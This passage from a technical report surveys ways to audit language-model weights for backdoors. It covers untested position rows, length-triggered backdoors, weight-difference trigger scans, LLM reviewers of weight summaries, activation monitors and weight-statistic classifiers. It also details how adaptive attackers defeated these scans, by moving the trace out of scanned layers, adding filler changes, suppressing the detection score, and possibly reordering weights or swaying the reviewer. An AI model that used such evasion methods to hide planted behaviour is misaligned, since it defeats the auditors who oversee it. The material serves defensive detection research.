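where $e_x$ is the embedding row of the current token and $c$ is everything that attention and earlier layers have added to it. The files contain $r_i$ and $e_x$, but $c$ depends on the rest of the text. In the first layer, $c$ is only the output of one attention step. It accumulates with depth, so the token's own row becomes a smaller part of the score. The fixed assignments in DeepSeek-V4's early expert layers avoid this problem.

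Measurements fit this account. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a coding context. The two uses shared many experts in the first layer and fewer in later ones. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) likewise found that token identity dominates routing in the input layers but not in the middle ones. In the model described in *Geometric Routing*, "bank" shared only 14% to 33% of its experts between "muddy river bank" and "The central bank".

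*Semantic Parallelism* (2025) reports that the routers in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B tend strongly to send a given token to the same experts whatever the context. A table of each token's past selections predicted expert choices well enough to help schedule work across processors. But making this table requires running the model, so the result doesn't show that embedding rows alone would give the same predictions.

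Lists of tokens are also poor descriptions of what an expert does. Lasy and colleagues used the 100 tokens most often sent to each expert in gpt-oss-20b to predict whether the router had selected that expert in new passages. The average F1 score, which combines missed selections and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.30. Always answering "selected" would have scored 0.26. Written descriptions based on their features scored 0.49.

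The two findings are compatible because each expert handles many tokens. The router in gpt-oss-20b picks four of 32 experts for each token, so an average expert handles an eighth of all tokens. If routing depended only on the token, that would be about 25,000 of the 201,088 vocabulary entries, and a list of 100 would leave out nearly all of them. Alignment is more useful for going from a token to its experts. When a token's embedding row already looks suspicious, the auditor can estimate which experts the token would reach in the first layers and check whether those experts differ from the base model.

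## Checking positions beyond the tested length

Tests also cover a limited range of text lengths. A benchmark of short questions may never exceed 512 tokens, although Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepts up to 262,144. How the model represents position determines what such a benchmark leaves untested.

### Learned position tables

Models with a stored position table add the vector for each position to the token's embedding row. In the notation of Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, the vector that enters the first layer for token $w_i$ at position $i$ is

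$$x_i=\theta_W[w_i]+\theta_P[i],$$

where $\theta_W$ is the token table and $\theta_P$ the position table. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, list BERT, GPT-2 and OPT (a family of open models from Meta) among the models that work this way.

Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives the default size of GPT-2's table as 1,024 positions, with vectors of 768 numbers. Numbering starts at 0, so a test whose longest text has 512 tokens, answer included, reads rows 0 to 511. The unread part is

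$$(1{,}024-512)\times 768=393{,}216\ \text{parameters}.$$

That is half of the table and about 0.3% of the smallest GPT-2 model.

The row a model reads depends on the position number, not the text's length. Sinha and colleagues gave models short sentences but started the numbering at 100 or more, so the models read higher rows. An evaluator could cover more rows this way without using longer texts, but the results would be hard to interpret because most of the models did worse on shifted sentences. GPT-2 assigned more than 70% of sentences their highest probability when they were not shifted.

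### Position pinning

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) prove in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* that position rows that training never reached behave like the input rows of absent tokens. If no training text is longer than $L_{\max}$ tokens, every row $p_j$ with $j\ge L_{\max}$ has exactly zero gradient, so it keeps its starting value or decays towards zero. They call the result position pinning because an attention head trained on short texts keeps attending to some position inside the trained range when the text gets longer.

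The check used a model with a single attention head, which had to copy the token a fixed number of places before the end of texts 8 to 16 tokens long. On longer texts, its accuracy fell to between 8% and 10%, compared with 5% for guessing. The table shows the average length of the position vectors.

| Decay strength $\lambda$ | Rows inside the trained range | Rows outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.18 | 8.08 |
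| 0.0001 | 3.83 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.20 |

The untrained rows shrank much faster than the weight-decay formula given earlier predicts. With a learning rate of 0.001 and 4,000 steps, the weaker decay should have removed about 0.04% of a row's length. The likely reason is the optimiser, Adam, which rescales each weight's update. If the decay term is rescaled too, every entry of the row moves towards zero at about the same speed, however weak the decay. An untrained row can then change direction as well as shrink, so an auditor can't always expect to find its original direction.

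The rows to audit are those for positions beyond the longest test input but within the longest training text. Rows past that range contain nothing learned, unless someone edited them after training.

The size of the position table is a poor guide to that boundary, because training may not have covered the whole table well. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, has 77 text positions, but *Long-CLIP* (2024) found that its retrieval accuracy improves only slowly once captions exceed 20 tokens. Typical document length can understate coverage. As Sinha and colleagues point out, training software often packs several short texts into one window, so short documents can train even the highest rows. The auditor should ask the developer for the length of the packed training sequences.

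### Static checks of a position table

Unlike token rows, position rows have a natural order, so an auditor can compare each one with its neighbours. The simplest check is to plot the length of each row against its position. *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (Gibson, 2025) reports that GPT-2's row lengths vary only moderately after about the first 100 positions, so an unusually long row at position 700 would stand out.

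Smoothness is a more sensitive check. Yedidia, in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that three directions account for about 90% of the variance between the rows of the smallest GPT-2, and that the rows trace out a helix along them. An auditor can measure how far each row departs from the midpoint of its neighbours:

$$c_i=p_i-\tfrac12\,(p_{i-1}+p_{i+1}).$$

If somebody adds a vector $\delta$ to row $j$ alone, $c_j$ changes by $\delta$, and $c_{j-1}$ and $c_{j+1}$ each change by $-\delta/2$. That pattern identifies the row. If they add the same $\delta$ to a whole block of rows, the $c$ values change only at the edges of the block.

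Rows should be compared only with other rows in the same table, because the patterns differ between models. Luo and Love found regular oscillations in the similarity between GPT-2's rows, but not in those of the larger OPT models, and training on Python code produced different patterns again. Rows that depart from a helix are therefore suspicious only if the model's other rows follow one.

The third check measures how far each row has shifted from a reference model, as for token rows. Every text longer than $i$ tokens updates row $i$, so fine-tuning on texts of mixed lengths should generally change early rows more often than late ones. If the developer says that no fine-tuning sequence exceeded 512 tokens, the rows beyond that length should show no change except decay. A cluster of large shifts around position 700 would contradict that claim.

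Rows at the two ends of a table often look odd for harmless reasons. Many attention heads direct spare attention to the first token, and *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces this partly to an alignment between the first position's vector and a fixed vector that the heads add to their queries. Yedidia found that row 1023 was an outlier and could not explain it. In *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*, the same row of a much smaller model appears near the origin of the plot. One possible cause is that the training software cut text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and used the last token only as a prediction target, never as an input. Row 1023 would then never have received a gradient.

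An abrupt change in a position-embedding table shows that something treated the positions on either side differently. It doesn't show what the rows make the model do, or that anyone meant harm. Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, found an obvious gap in BERT's table at position 128. BERT's developers had trained it first on texts of 128 tokens and then on texts of 512. An auditor should compare any jump with the training schedule, because a change of training length could explain a break at 128 but not a single strange row at 700.

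Rows can also be very smooth without being well trained. *FineLIP* (2025) extends CLIP's table to 248 positions by keeping the first 20 rows and interpolating between the others. With linear interpolation, $c_i$ is zero for most of the new rows before they are trained.

If a row looks suspicious, the auditor can calculate which positions an attention head prefers. A head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can attend to, and the dot product of the two determines how strongly it attends to that token. Ignoring normalisation, the part of the first-layer score that depends only on positions $i$ and $j$ is proportional to $p_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,p_j$, which can be computed from the files. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) used GPT-2's weights to show that some of its position preferences oscillate with distance and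 others change linearly. A strong preference for one interior position would be unusual, though a head can learn one. In *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026), single heads with a learned table learned to attend to exactly position 2 or position 5, but heads with relative encodings did not.

A normal position table is little evidence that the layers after it are normal too. Wang and Chen used a linear formula to recover position numbers from the first 512 rows of GPT-2's table, with an average error of about one position. Later layers can therefore distinguish position 400 from position 600 using ordinary rows, and fine-tuning could make them respond to the difference without changing the table.

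### Rotary encoding

Most current models have no position table. They use rotary position encoding, which Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *LeRoPE*, describe as the standard choice. Each attention head splits its query and key vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a head of width $d$, pair $m$ turns by $\theta_m$ radians per token:

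$$\theta_m=b^{-2m/d},\quad m=0,\dots,\tfrac d2-1,\qquad R(\varphi)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\varphi&-\sin\varphi\\ \sin\varphi&\cos\varphi\end{pmatrix}.$$

The base $b$ is a fixed setting, typically 10,000. The score between a query $q$ at position $s$ and a key $k$ at position $t$ is, before scaling,

$$\sum_m \big(R(s\theta_m)\,q^{(m)}\big)^{\top}R(t\theta_m)\,k^{(m)}=\sum_m q^{(m)\top}R\big((t-s)\theta_m\big)\,k^{(m)}.$$

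The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the tokens. A longer text produces larger angles but uses no new rows. Karypis and colleagues also trained models that learn the rotation speeds. These models store only one extra number per pair, and every input uses it.

The pairs turn at very different speeds. For a head of width 64 and a base of 10,000, the formula gives:

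| Pair $m$ | Tokens per full turn | Turns across 512 tokens | Turns across 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 81 | 5,215 |
| 16 | 628 | 0.81 | 52 |
| 24 | 6,283 | 0.08 | 5.2 |
| 31 | 47,117 | 0.01 | 0.70 |

Half of the 32 pairs don't complete a full turn within 512 tokens, and the slowest turns less than four degrees. Bases can be as high as a million, according to *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026). With that base, the slowest pair would turn about a twentieth of a degree.

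Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, write a pair's contribution to the score at distance $r$ in a form that makes the consequence clear:

$$a\cos(\theta_m r)+b'\sin(\theta_m r),$$

where $a$ and $b'$ depend on the query and the key. For the slowest pair in a 512-token test, the cosine stays above 0.997 and the sine below 0.07. The test therefore measures $a$ but hardly registers $b'$. At a distance of about 11,800 tokens the pair has made a quarter turn, and the contribution is almost entirely $b'$.

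Slow pairs matter in practice. Wu and colleagues found that low frequencies dominate the attention scores in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and that this pattern barely changes between general instructions and mathematics problems. The pattern was absent before training, so they conclude that it is a property of the learned query and key weights. Karypis and colleagues cite other researchers who think the slowest pairs mainly carry meaning, not position. Even if that is right, a pair that has made a quarter turn gives a different score for the same content.

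A model applies its query and key matrices to every input, so any inventory would count them as used. Untested behaviour at long lengths depends on these and other shared weights, so a list of unused parameters won't reveal it. Rotary models such as Pythia also have no position matrix to inspect, so *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) estimated one by running the Pythia models on random tokens and averaging their internal vectors at each position.

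Rotary encoding makes short tests somewhat more informative about long texts. A head that has learned to look three tokens back can do so at any position. Singh and colleagues trained a rotary model on texts of at most 16 tokens, and it copied the adjacent token correctly 83% of the time at 48 tokens. But in a longer text, attention is divided among more tokens. On a similar task, a four-head model's peak attention fell from 0.67 at 12 tokens to 0.30 at 48. Long texts also contain distances between tokens that don't occur in short ones, and a 512-token test covers only about 0.2% of the distances possible within 262,144 tokens.

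Length-dependent behaviour can also be deliberate. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) made language models' behaviour depend on input length alone.

### Components that matter only in long texts

Some rotary models do contain separate parameters that short tests don't constrain. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an indexer, a small learned component that scores the preceding tokens and lets attention use only the highest-scoring ones. *IndexCache* (2026) gives the number selected as 2,048. In a text of 2,048 tokens or fewer, the indexer selects every preceding token regardless of score, so replacing its weights would not change any output, even if the software still computes the scores. *LiteTopK* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 uses the same mechanism, so the auditor should look up the selection size in each model's configuration. If no test text exceeds that size,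 the indexer should be added to the list of unread parameters.

A smaller case involves models that adjust their rotation speeds for long contexts. Hugging Face documents a scheme with two lists of scaling factors, one for short contexts and one for long. Each list has one factor per pair, and an auditor can read both lists directly from the configuration file.

### Setting the test length

The evaluator should test at the longest length the deployed product permits, or the operator should lower the limit to the longest length tested. With a learned position table, one text of maximum length is enough to make the model read every row, although reading a row once is a weak test of it. With rotary encoding, long tests at least reach the largest angles. Testing several intermediate lengths is also sensible, because behaviour could change at any of them.

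The tests should also measure the behaviour the evaluator cares about. Karypis and colleagues hid a fact at eleven depths in a long text and asked their models to retrieve it, which is a standard test of long-context ability. That test doesn't show whether a model still refuses harmful requests after 100,000 tokens of conversation. The evaluator can check this by placing the ordinary safety tests after long stretches of harmless text and comparing the scores with those at short lengths.

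Lowering the limit takes less work. In a model with a position table, it makes the higher rows unreachable. In a rotary model, it keeps every distance within the tested range, though the content at those distances can still be untested. Like the inventory, the limit must count all of the model's input, not only the user's latest message.

Raising the length limit can also change a model's behaviour on short texts. Position interpolation, a common way to extend a rotary model, divides every rotation speed by the same factor, which changes the relative rotation between even neighbouring tokens. The code in vLLM's *phi3 long rope scaled rope* switches to the long-context factors whenever the permitted length exceeds the original one, however short the input is. The evaluator should therefore run the short tests with the same length limit and scaling settings as the deployed product.

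## Reading what a fine-tune changed

A list of unused parameters doesn't help with the attention and feed-forward weights, which every test uses. If the suspect model is a fine-tune of a model the auditor trusts, the auditor can subtract the trusted model's weights from the suspect model's and study the difference.

### What subtraction leaves

For any matrix in the model, the weight difference is $\Delta W=W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{ref}}$. If the same vector $a$ enters that matrix in both models, the outputs differ by exactly

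$$W_{\text{suspect}}\,a-W_{\text{ref}}\,a=\Delta W\,a.$$

In Khilar's models, an ordinary fine-tune changed the weights by about 0.1% of their norm or less. The suspect's matrix is therefore almost entirely the same as the base model's, so inspecting it alone reveals little about the fine-tune.

What remains also has a useful structure. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, work through the simplest case, in which training repeatedly adjusts a matrix $M$ on a single input vector $v$. If $g_t$ is the gradient with respect to the matrix's output at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then after $T$ steps

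$$M_T-M_0=-\eta\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_t\Big)v^{\top}.$$

The vector on the right, $v$, is the input that caused the change. The sum in brackets is the direction in which the matrix's output moved. Multiplying the difference by $v$ gives a large result, while multiplying it by any vector perpendicular to $v$ gives zero. Real fine-tuning mixes thousands of inputs, so their changes overlap, but the formula still suggests two approaches. An auditor can look for inputs that give a large result, which might reveal a trigger, or for what the difference adds to the output, which might reveal the planted behaviour. Khilar tried the first approach and Bulut tried the second.

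### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Khilar's backdoored models, which agree with a user's wrong answer after a trigger phrase, have unchanged embedding tables, so the shifts of their rows reveal nothing. Khilar instead measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token:

$$\sigma_l(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M_l}\big\lVert \Delta W_l^{M}\,x_l[k]\big\rVert .$$

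Here $x_l[k]$ is the vector that represents token $k$ when it enters layer $l$, and $\mathcal M_l$ is a group of matrices that receive this vector. Each layer has two such groups, one in the attention step and one in the feed-forward step. Khilar calls each group a site and scans the ten sites in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The score $\sigma_l(k)$, which Khilar calls salience, is large if fine-tuning changed what the site computes for that token.

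A token's embedding row approximates $x_l[k]$ poorly in later layers, so Khilar runs the base model on the token after each of five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the vectors that enter each layer. This takes under 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the results for every suspect model built on the same base model. In a test on 12 backdoored models, some with unchanged early layers, this method found the right word in all 12, while using embedding rows at every layer found it in eight.

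Ranking tokens by raw salience doesn't work, because some tokens score highly after almost any fine-tuning. Their vectors point in directions that training on this base model tends to change. Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes and found a correlation of 0.78 between their raw scores. A high score therefore mostly reflects the base model and is weak evidence of a backdoor.

The remedy is to ask whether a token's score is unusual for that token. The auditor makes at least six clean fine-tunes of the base. One serves as the reference that the auditor subtracts from the suspect, which also cancels some of the change that any fine-tuning causes. The other five form ten pairs, and the auditor computes the salience of every token in the difference between each pair. These ten values give each token a normal mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ at each site. The token's final score $z$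 is its distance from that mean, counted in standard deviations:

$$z=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-m}{s}.$$

In a made-up example, a common token has a salience of 5.0 in the suspect, while clean pairs average 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its $z$ is only 0.5. A rare token with a salience of 2.0, a clean average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a $z$ of 12 and now ranks far above the common one. On three backdoored models, Khilar recovered the trigger every time with this step and never without it. The clean fine-tunes don't have to be trained on the suspect's task.

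The method scores each token by its highest $z$ across the sites, discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, and returns the top remaining token.

### From "Quartz ledger" to "ledger"

One of the trigger phrases was "Quartz ledger:", which the tokenizer splits into "Qu", "artz", " ledger" and ":". Khilar also trained the model to answer honestly after similar phrases, including "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:". Khilar's method scored all 49,152 tokens and ranked "ledger" first, whereas a method that only detected unusual opening phrases could easily have returned "tally" or "Safety".

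The auditor then knows one word of the phrase, but not the rest of it or what the phrase does. Khilar suggests trying the obvious completions, which still requires running the suspect model, though with far fewer inputs to try. The ranking also covers tokens that no evaluation used, so a short test set doesn't limit it.

Khilar committed to the scoring method in writing before creating the trigger phrases for the main test. The method recovered a trigger token from 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, both of which have fewer than 0.4 billion parameters. It also succeeded on all six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar leaves these out of the count because the clean versions of that model answered only 57% of the ordinary questions correctly.

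These are good results in a narrow setting. All the backdoors did the same thing in the same question-answering task, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples. Khilar hasn't tried the standardised score on larger models. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, raw salience ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th. This doesn't show that the standardised score would fail there too, because raw salience also failed on GPT-2-medium, where the standardised score worked.

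An auditor with many models to screen may first want to know which ones have a backdoor. Khilar flags a model if its highest $z$ exceeds the highest value from a set of held-out clean models. At first this wrongly flagged two of six clean models, because they had been trained at a lower learning rate than the comparison models. Rescaling every difference to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the method still flagged every backdoored model in that test.

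### The score shows a trace, not the mechanism

The scanned weights can score high without producing the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base-model value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The scan covers only some of the matrices in every other early layer, and the behaviour was spread redundantly over more of the network. Resetting any four consecutive layers never removed it, and in three models Khilar had to reset the first 7, 9 and 15 layers, respectively, to do so.

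The trace can also outlast the backdoor. In one Qwen model, further training on clean data destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked a trigger token first. So the score is evidence that fine-tuning treated a token specially, but the auditor needs other evidence to tell whether the backdoor still works.

Harmless training can leave a similar trace. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that a model that sees a trigger phrase without learning any bad behaviour also learns to read the phrase. A method tested only against the base model may therefore be detecting the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. Khilar's controls for the trigger "Zenith protocol:" illustrate this. Ranked by raw salience against the base model, "protocol" came between first and fifth in three backdoored models, 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune, and 107th in a model trained on the same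 phrases with honest answers. The last rank is well below those in the backdoored models, but still in the top 0.25% of the vocabulary.

Researchers can include such models when they measure a method's false alarms, but an auditor with a single suspect model can't deliberately make one without already knowing the phrase.

### Attackers who know the method

An adaptive attacker knows the detection method and trains the model to defeat it. Khilar also acted as an adaptive attacker, with mixed results for the defender.

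When the attacker left the earliest layers unchanged, the method still recovered a trigger token in 12 of 14 models, because the trace moved to later layers that the scan also covers. The two misses were separately trained models with the same trigger phrase. When the attacker kept the attack out of more layers and filled those layers with unrelated changes, recovery fell to 0 of 16, because the trace was beyond the scanned layers and the filler made the scanned layers look normal. With one kind of filler, the attack's success rate did not drop.

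Scanning more layers doesn't solve the problem. On one of these models, a scan of three deeper layers ranked the trigger first, but a scan of layers 0 to 20 missed it. Even in clean models, the maximum score ranges from 0.9 to 14.7 across sites, so scores from a noisy site can outweigh those from an informative one. Khilar tried dividing each site's scores by its clean maximum, but recovery of ordinary backdoors fell from eight of eight to three of eight. The trigger tended to show most clearly at the noisiest sites, so the correction removed the signal too.

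The most serious attacker trained the model to keep Khilar's score low for the trigger. Recovery fell to 0 of 2 at all four strengths of this training, while the attack success rate stayed at 1.00 and ordinary accuracy didn't change. The trigger still ranked first at some individual site in all eight models, so reporting the top token from each site, not just the top token overall, might catch this attacker. However, for one of the two triggers that site was in layer 12, outside the usual scan, and Khilar hasn't measured how many clean models a longer list would wrongly flag.

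Khilar also abandoned three rules for choosing which layers to scan, all based on the size of the suspect model's weight changes. Low-effort attacks broke two of them, and Khilar expects the third to fail against a longer version of an attack already tried. Since an attacker controls the size of those changes, an auditor should rely on the suspect model as little as possible when choosing which layers to scan.

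### A summary of the change and a statement of intent

Bulut instead looks at what the fine-tune makes the model more likely to write. The backdoor in this study redirects web requests in generated code, for example from an address ending in ".test" to one ending in ".invalid".

A script compares the suspect model with its base and writes one page of text with two tables. For the first table, it uses singular value decomposition to find the strongest directions in the weight difference of each matrix that writes to the model's internal vector, in every layer. It compares these directions, and the output weights that changed most, with the rows of the output table and lists the tokens that match best. For the second table, it takes the 115 distinct tokens in the answers to six example tasks. It passes each token's embedding row through the last layer's feed-forward step with the old weights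 and then the new ones, and lists the five tokens that the change favours most.

In a typical backdoored model, one row of the second table showed that the change favoured "invalid" at the token "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes had such a row. Its score of 9.9 was unremarkable, since the top rows for clean models scored from 5.8 to 14.2. The row is suspicious because of what the two words mean at the end of a web address, which a numerical threshold can't take into account.

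A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then reads the page along with a brief that describes in a few sentences what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. In the standard brief, the developer wanted better code for web requests and no change in where requests go. GPT-6 Astra gives a probability that the fine-tune does something relevant to security that the brief doesn't cover. Bulut counts the suspect as flagged if that probability is above 50%.

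The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean fine-tunes (2.2%). Detection was harder when poisoned examples were rarer. The reviewer flagged 15 of 16 models when poisoned examples made up 22% of the training data, but 11 of 16 when they made up 4%.

Two controls show that the reviewer's verdicts depended on the rows that showed the redirect and on the brief. When Bulut deleted those rows, the reviewer flagged none of the 47 models, whereas deleting the same number of other rows left 41 flagged. When the brief said that the developer wanted this redirect, the reviewer flagged only one model. The brief matters because a company may be moving its code to a new domain, and nobody can tell from the weights alone whether anyone asked for a change.

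### How much the language model and the weights add

Most of the language model's accuracy seems to come from the information on the page. Bulut wrote a simple script that looks for a new word at a token from a web address. It flagged 40 backdoored models, as many as the language model did, but also flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Over a wider set of comparisons, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on models that should be flagged and the accuracy on those that shouldn't) was 92.8% for the language model and 88.8% for the script, a difference that was not statistically significant.

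The language model may still be more practical, because it can read a brief in plain words and needs no threshold set for each model. In a small trial on a one-billion-parameter model, the language model flagged all nine backdoored fine-tunes and none of the 27 clean ones. The script, with its old threshold, wrongly flagged 17 of the clean ones. The choice of language model also matters, since a smaller one that Bulut ran locally flagged none of the 47.

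The language model did better when it read the results of the output comparison described earlier, which runs the base and suspect models on the six example tasks.

| Models | Flagged from the weight summary | Flagged from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 47 backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 | 46 |
| 80 clean full fine-tunes | 0 | 0 |
| 48 backdoored adapters | 0 | 41 |
| 48 clean adapters | 0 | 1 |

The gap between 40 and 46 for full fine-tunes could be chance ($p=0.07$), but the gap for adapters is far too large to be. An adapter made with LoRA keeps the original matrices fixed and adds the product of two small trained matrices to some of them. Bulut's adapters changed only attention matrices, so the feed-forward step in the last layer was identical in the base and the suspect, and the second table was empty. This failure is specific to one summary, and other ways of reading an adapter's weights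 might work. An auditor can foresee it by checking which matrices changed before relying on a summary of them.

The summary also worked much better for the kind of change Bulut designed it for. The reviewer flagged 14 of 16 redirects to another new domain and 11 of 16 to a look-alike one. It flagged only 6 of 15 models that sent an extra request, and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. It also flagged 2 of 16 models with two further kinds of harmful change that another language model proposed.

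Bulut didn't test an adaptive attacker. Such an attacker might try to influence the reviewer as well as hide the change, because whoever supplies the suspect model controls the weights from which the script writes the page the reviewer reads.

An auditor of a full fine-tune could use Khilar's method to suggest a backdoor's trigger word and Bulut's page to show its behaviour, then check both. Each gives only one of the two, and neither study combined them.

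### Can a language model read raw weights?

In Bulut's study, a script did the arithmetic before the language model received any input. Giving language models the weights has worked less well. In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave a language model the weights and an environment for running its own analysis code. The model identified the backdoored fine-tune in 17 of 17 pairs when the other model in the pair was clean, but flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models when it judged them one at a time. It often found the changed output but did not classify it as a backdoor without a trigger. The one-at-a-time result is more relevant to auditors, who seldom have a clean version of the suspect model for comparison.

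Special training helps language models read the weights of very small networks. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter language model that learned to predict the outputs of small transformers from their weights. Its accuracy stalled at 45% because it had learned a shortcut that ignored the weight matrices. After the researchers broke the calculation into steps, it reached 99.0% on transformers it hadn't seen. According to Bulut, these transformers had only about 2,000 parameters, and when the system detected 94% of the backdoored networks, it also flagged 20% of the clean ones.

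We can infer little about general-purpose language models from this result. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) argues that success by a model trained for the job, with code to do part of the calculation, isn't evidence that a model without that training can reason about weights unaided. For now, an auditor has better reason to trust a language model to interpret a short summary of the weights than to interpret the matrices themselves.

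### Directions that need inputs to interpret them

Zhong and Raghunathan use the weight difference to monitor a model while it runs. They apply singular value decomposition to the difference in each layer's attention output matrix and feed-forward output matrix, and keep the 20 strongest output directions from each. To calibrate the monitor, they run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its internal vectors and each direction. The monitor then flags any input that produces a similarity outside the recorded range for any direction.

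They tested nine combinations of trigger and training method on versions of Llama 2 7B, a much larger model than Khilar's or Bulut's. In eight of them, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of completions with a trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs.

Calibrating on more inputs reduces false alarms. If $n-1$ inputs set the range for one direction, a new input of the same kind has a $1/n$ chance of falling below the range and a $1/n$ chance of falling above it. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. Zhong and Raghunathan monitored 29 of the 32 layers, or 1,160 directions, and calibrated on about 45,000 conversations, which gives a limit of about 5%. The measured rate was lower, probably because one odd input tends to fall outside several ranges at once.

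In the ninth combination, the monitor caught only 67% of completions. Two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the calibration conversations. The recorded ranges had widened to include the model's reaction to them, so later uses looked normal. A monitor therefore works best when the trigger is absent from the calibration text.

To discover unknown behaviour, Zhong and Raghunathan also ran a million conversations through three popular models and looked at the ones that gave the most extreme values in each direction. They found several specialities, including writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. For OLMo, whose training data is public, they confirmed that about 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples were on that subject. However, political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples and didn't show up in any direction. They also point out that this kind of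 audit can't find a backdoor unless some of the conversations contain its trigger.

Computing the directions takes only the weights, but interpreting them this way requires running the suspect model. An auditor who doesn't want to run it can compare the directions with the output table instead, as Bulut's script does, but this will show only some kinds of change.

Subtraction also assumes that the two models' matrices still correspond entry by entry. An attacker could rearrange a model internally without changing its behaviour, so that the subtraction compares unrelated numbers. Zhong and Raghunathan note that the difference would then be suspiciously large, so an auditor should check its size before interpreting it.

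### When no base model exists

Khilar's method can't run without a base model, because the auditor has no trusted model to get the token vectors from and can't make clean fine-tunes for comparison. Bulut's script also has no base weights to subtract.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested their monitor without a base model, using directions from the suspect's full matrices. On five backdoored models, the version with a base had flagged at least 99% of completions with a trigger. Without the base, it flagged 100% on two models, 45% and 43% on two others, and 7% on the last. The false alarm rate was about 10% throughout, so on the last model the monitor did no better than flagging inputs at random. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that noise left over from each model's random starting weights hides the fine-tuning. An auditor who got a poor result without the base could not tell whether the suspect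 was clean or noise had hidden its fine-tuning.

Sometimes the base can be reconstructed. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* describes a method that needs several LoRA fine-tunes of the same missing model. Each of their matrices is the original matrix plus a low-rank change, meaning one built from only a few directions:

$$W_i=W_0+\Delta_i .$$

The method searches for a single $W_0$ that makes all the changes $\Delta_i$ low-rank. It needs no training data and worked on real models, including Stable Diffusion and Mistral. It doesn't help if the suspect is the only known fine-tune, or if the others weren't restricted to low-rank changes.

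The auditor also needs to be able to trust the base. If an attacker planted a backdoor before the base was published, both the base and the fine-tune contain it, and subtracting one from the other removes most of the evidence. The same applies to a capability the base learned in its original training. For a model a developer trained from scratch, the closest substitute for a base is an earlier saved version from the same training run. Subtracting that version shows only what changed afterwards, and the auditor has to rely on the developer for both sets of weights.

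## Classifying whole models by their weight statistics

An auditor with no trusted base can compare the suspect with a population of similar models instead. The auditor builds many models of the same type, some clean and some with a planted backdoor, and computes the same summary statistics from the weights of each. An ordinary classifier then learns to tell the two groups apart. In the simplest version, logistic regression, it turns a model's statistics $\varphi(\theta)$ into an estimated probability $p$ of a backdoor:

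$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot\varphi(\theta)+b)}}.$$

Training on the labelled models sets $w$ and $b$. Scoring a new model then requires only its weights, so the method is a static audit.

### The statistics

Reese and colleagues describe the statistics that teams in the TrojAI programme tried. The simplest are the moments of each weight matrix: its mean, its spread, its skewness and its kurtosis, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. Norms measure overall size. Singular values show whether a few directions dominate a matrix, which the stable rank expresses as one number:

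$$\text{stable rank}(W)=\frac{\lVert W\rVert_F^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where $\lVert W\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights and $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. A matrix with ten equal singular values and no others has a stable rank of 10, while one strong direction brings the number close to 1.

Each statistic could reveal a different change that a backdoor might make to the weights. A few strongly altered weights would raise the kurtosis, a larger overall update would raise the norm, and a simple rule linking one trigger to one response might add a dominant singular value. The classifier learns from the examples, so the auditor doesn't have to know in advance which change to look for.

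As with experts, reordering a layer's hidden units doesn't change its output, so the statistics must not depend on that order. Take a feed-forward step with matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and a function $\phi$ that acts on each number separately. For any matrix $P$ that only reorders the units,

$$W_2\,\phi(W_1x)=(W_2P^{\top})\,\phi(PW_1x).$$

A layer with 512 hidden units has 512! such arrangements, a number with more than 1,100 digits, and training from a random start can end in any of them. The weights in row 3 of one model may therefore have the same function as the weights in row 200 of another. Moments, norms and singular values are the same for every arrangement, so they avoid this problem.

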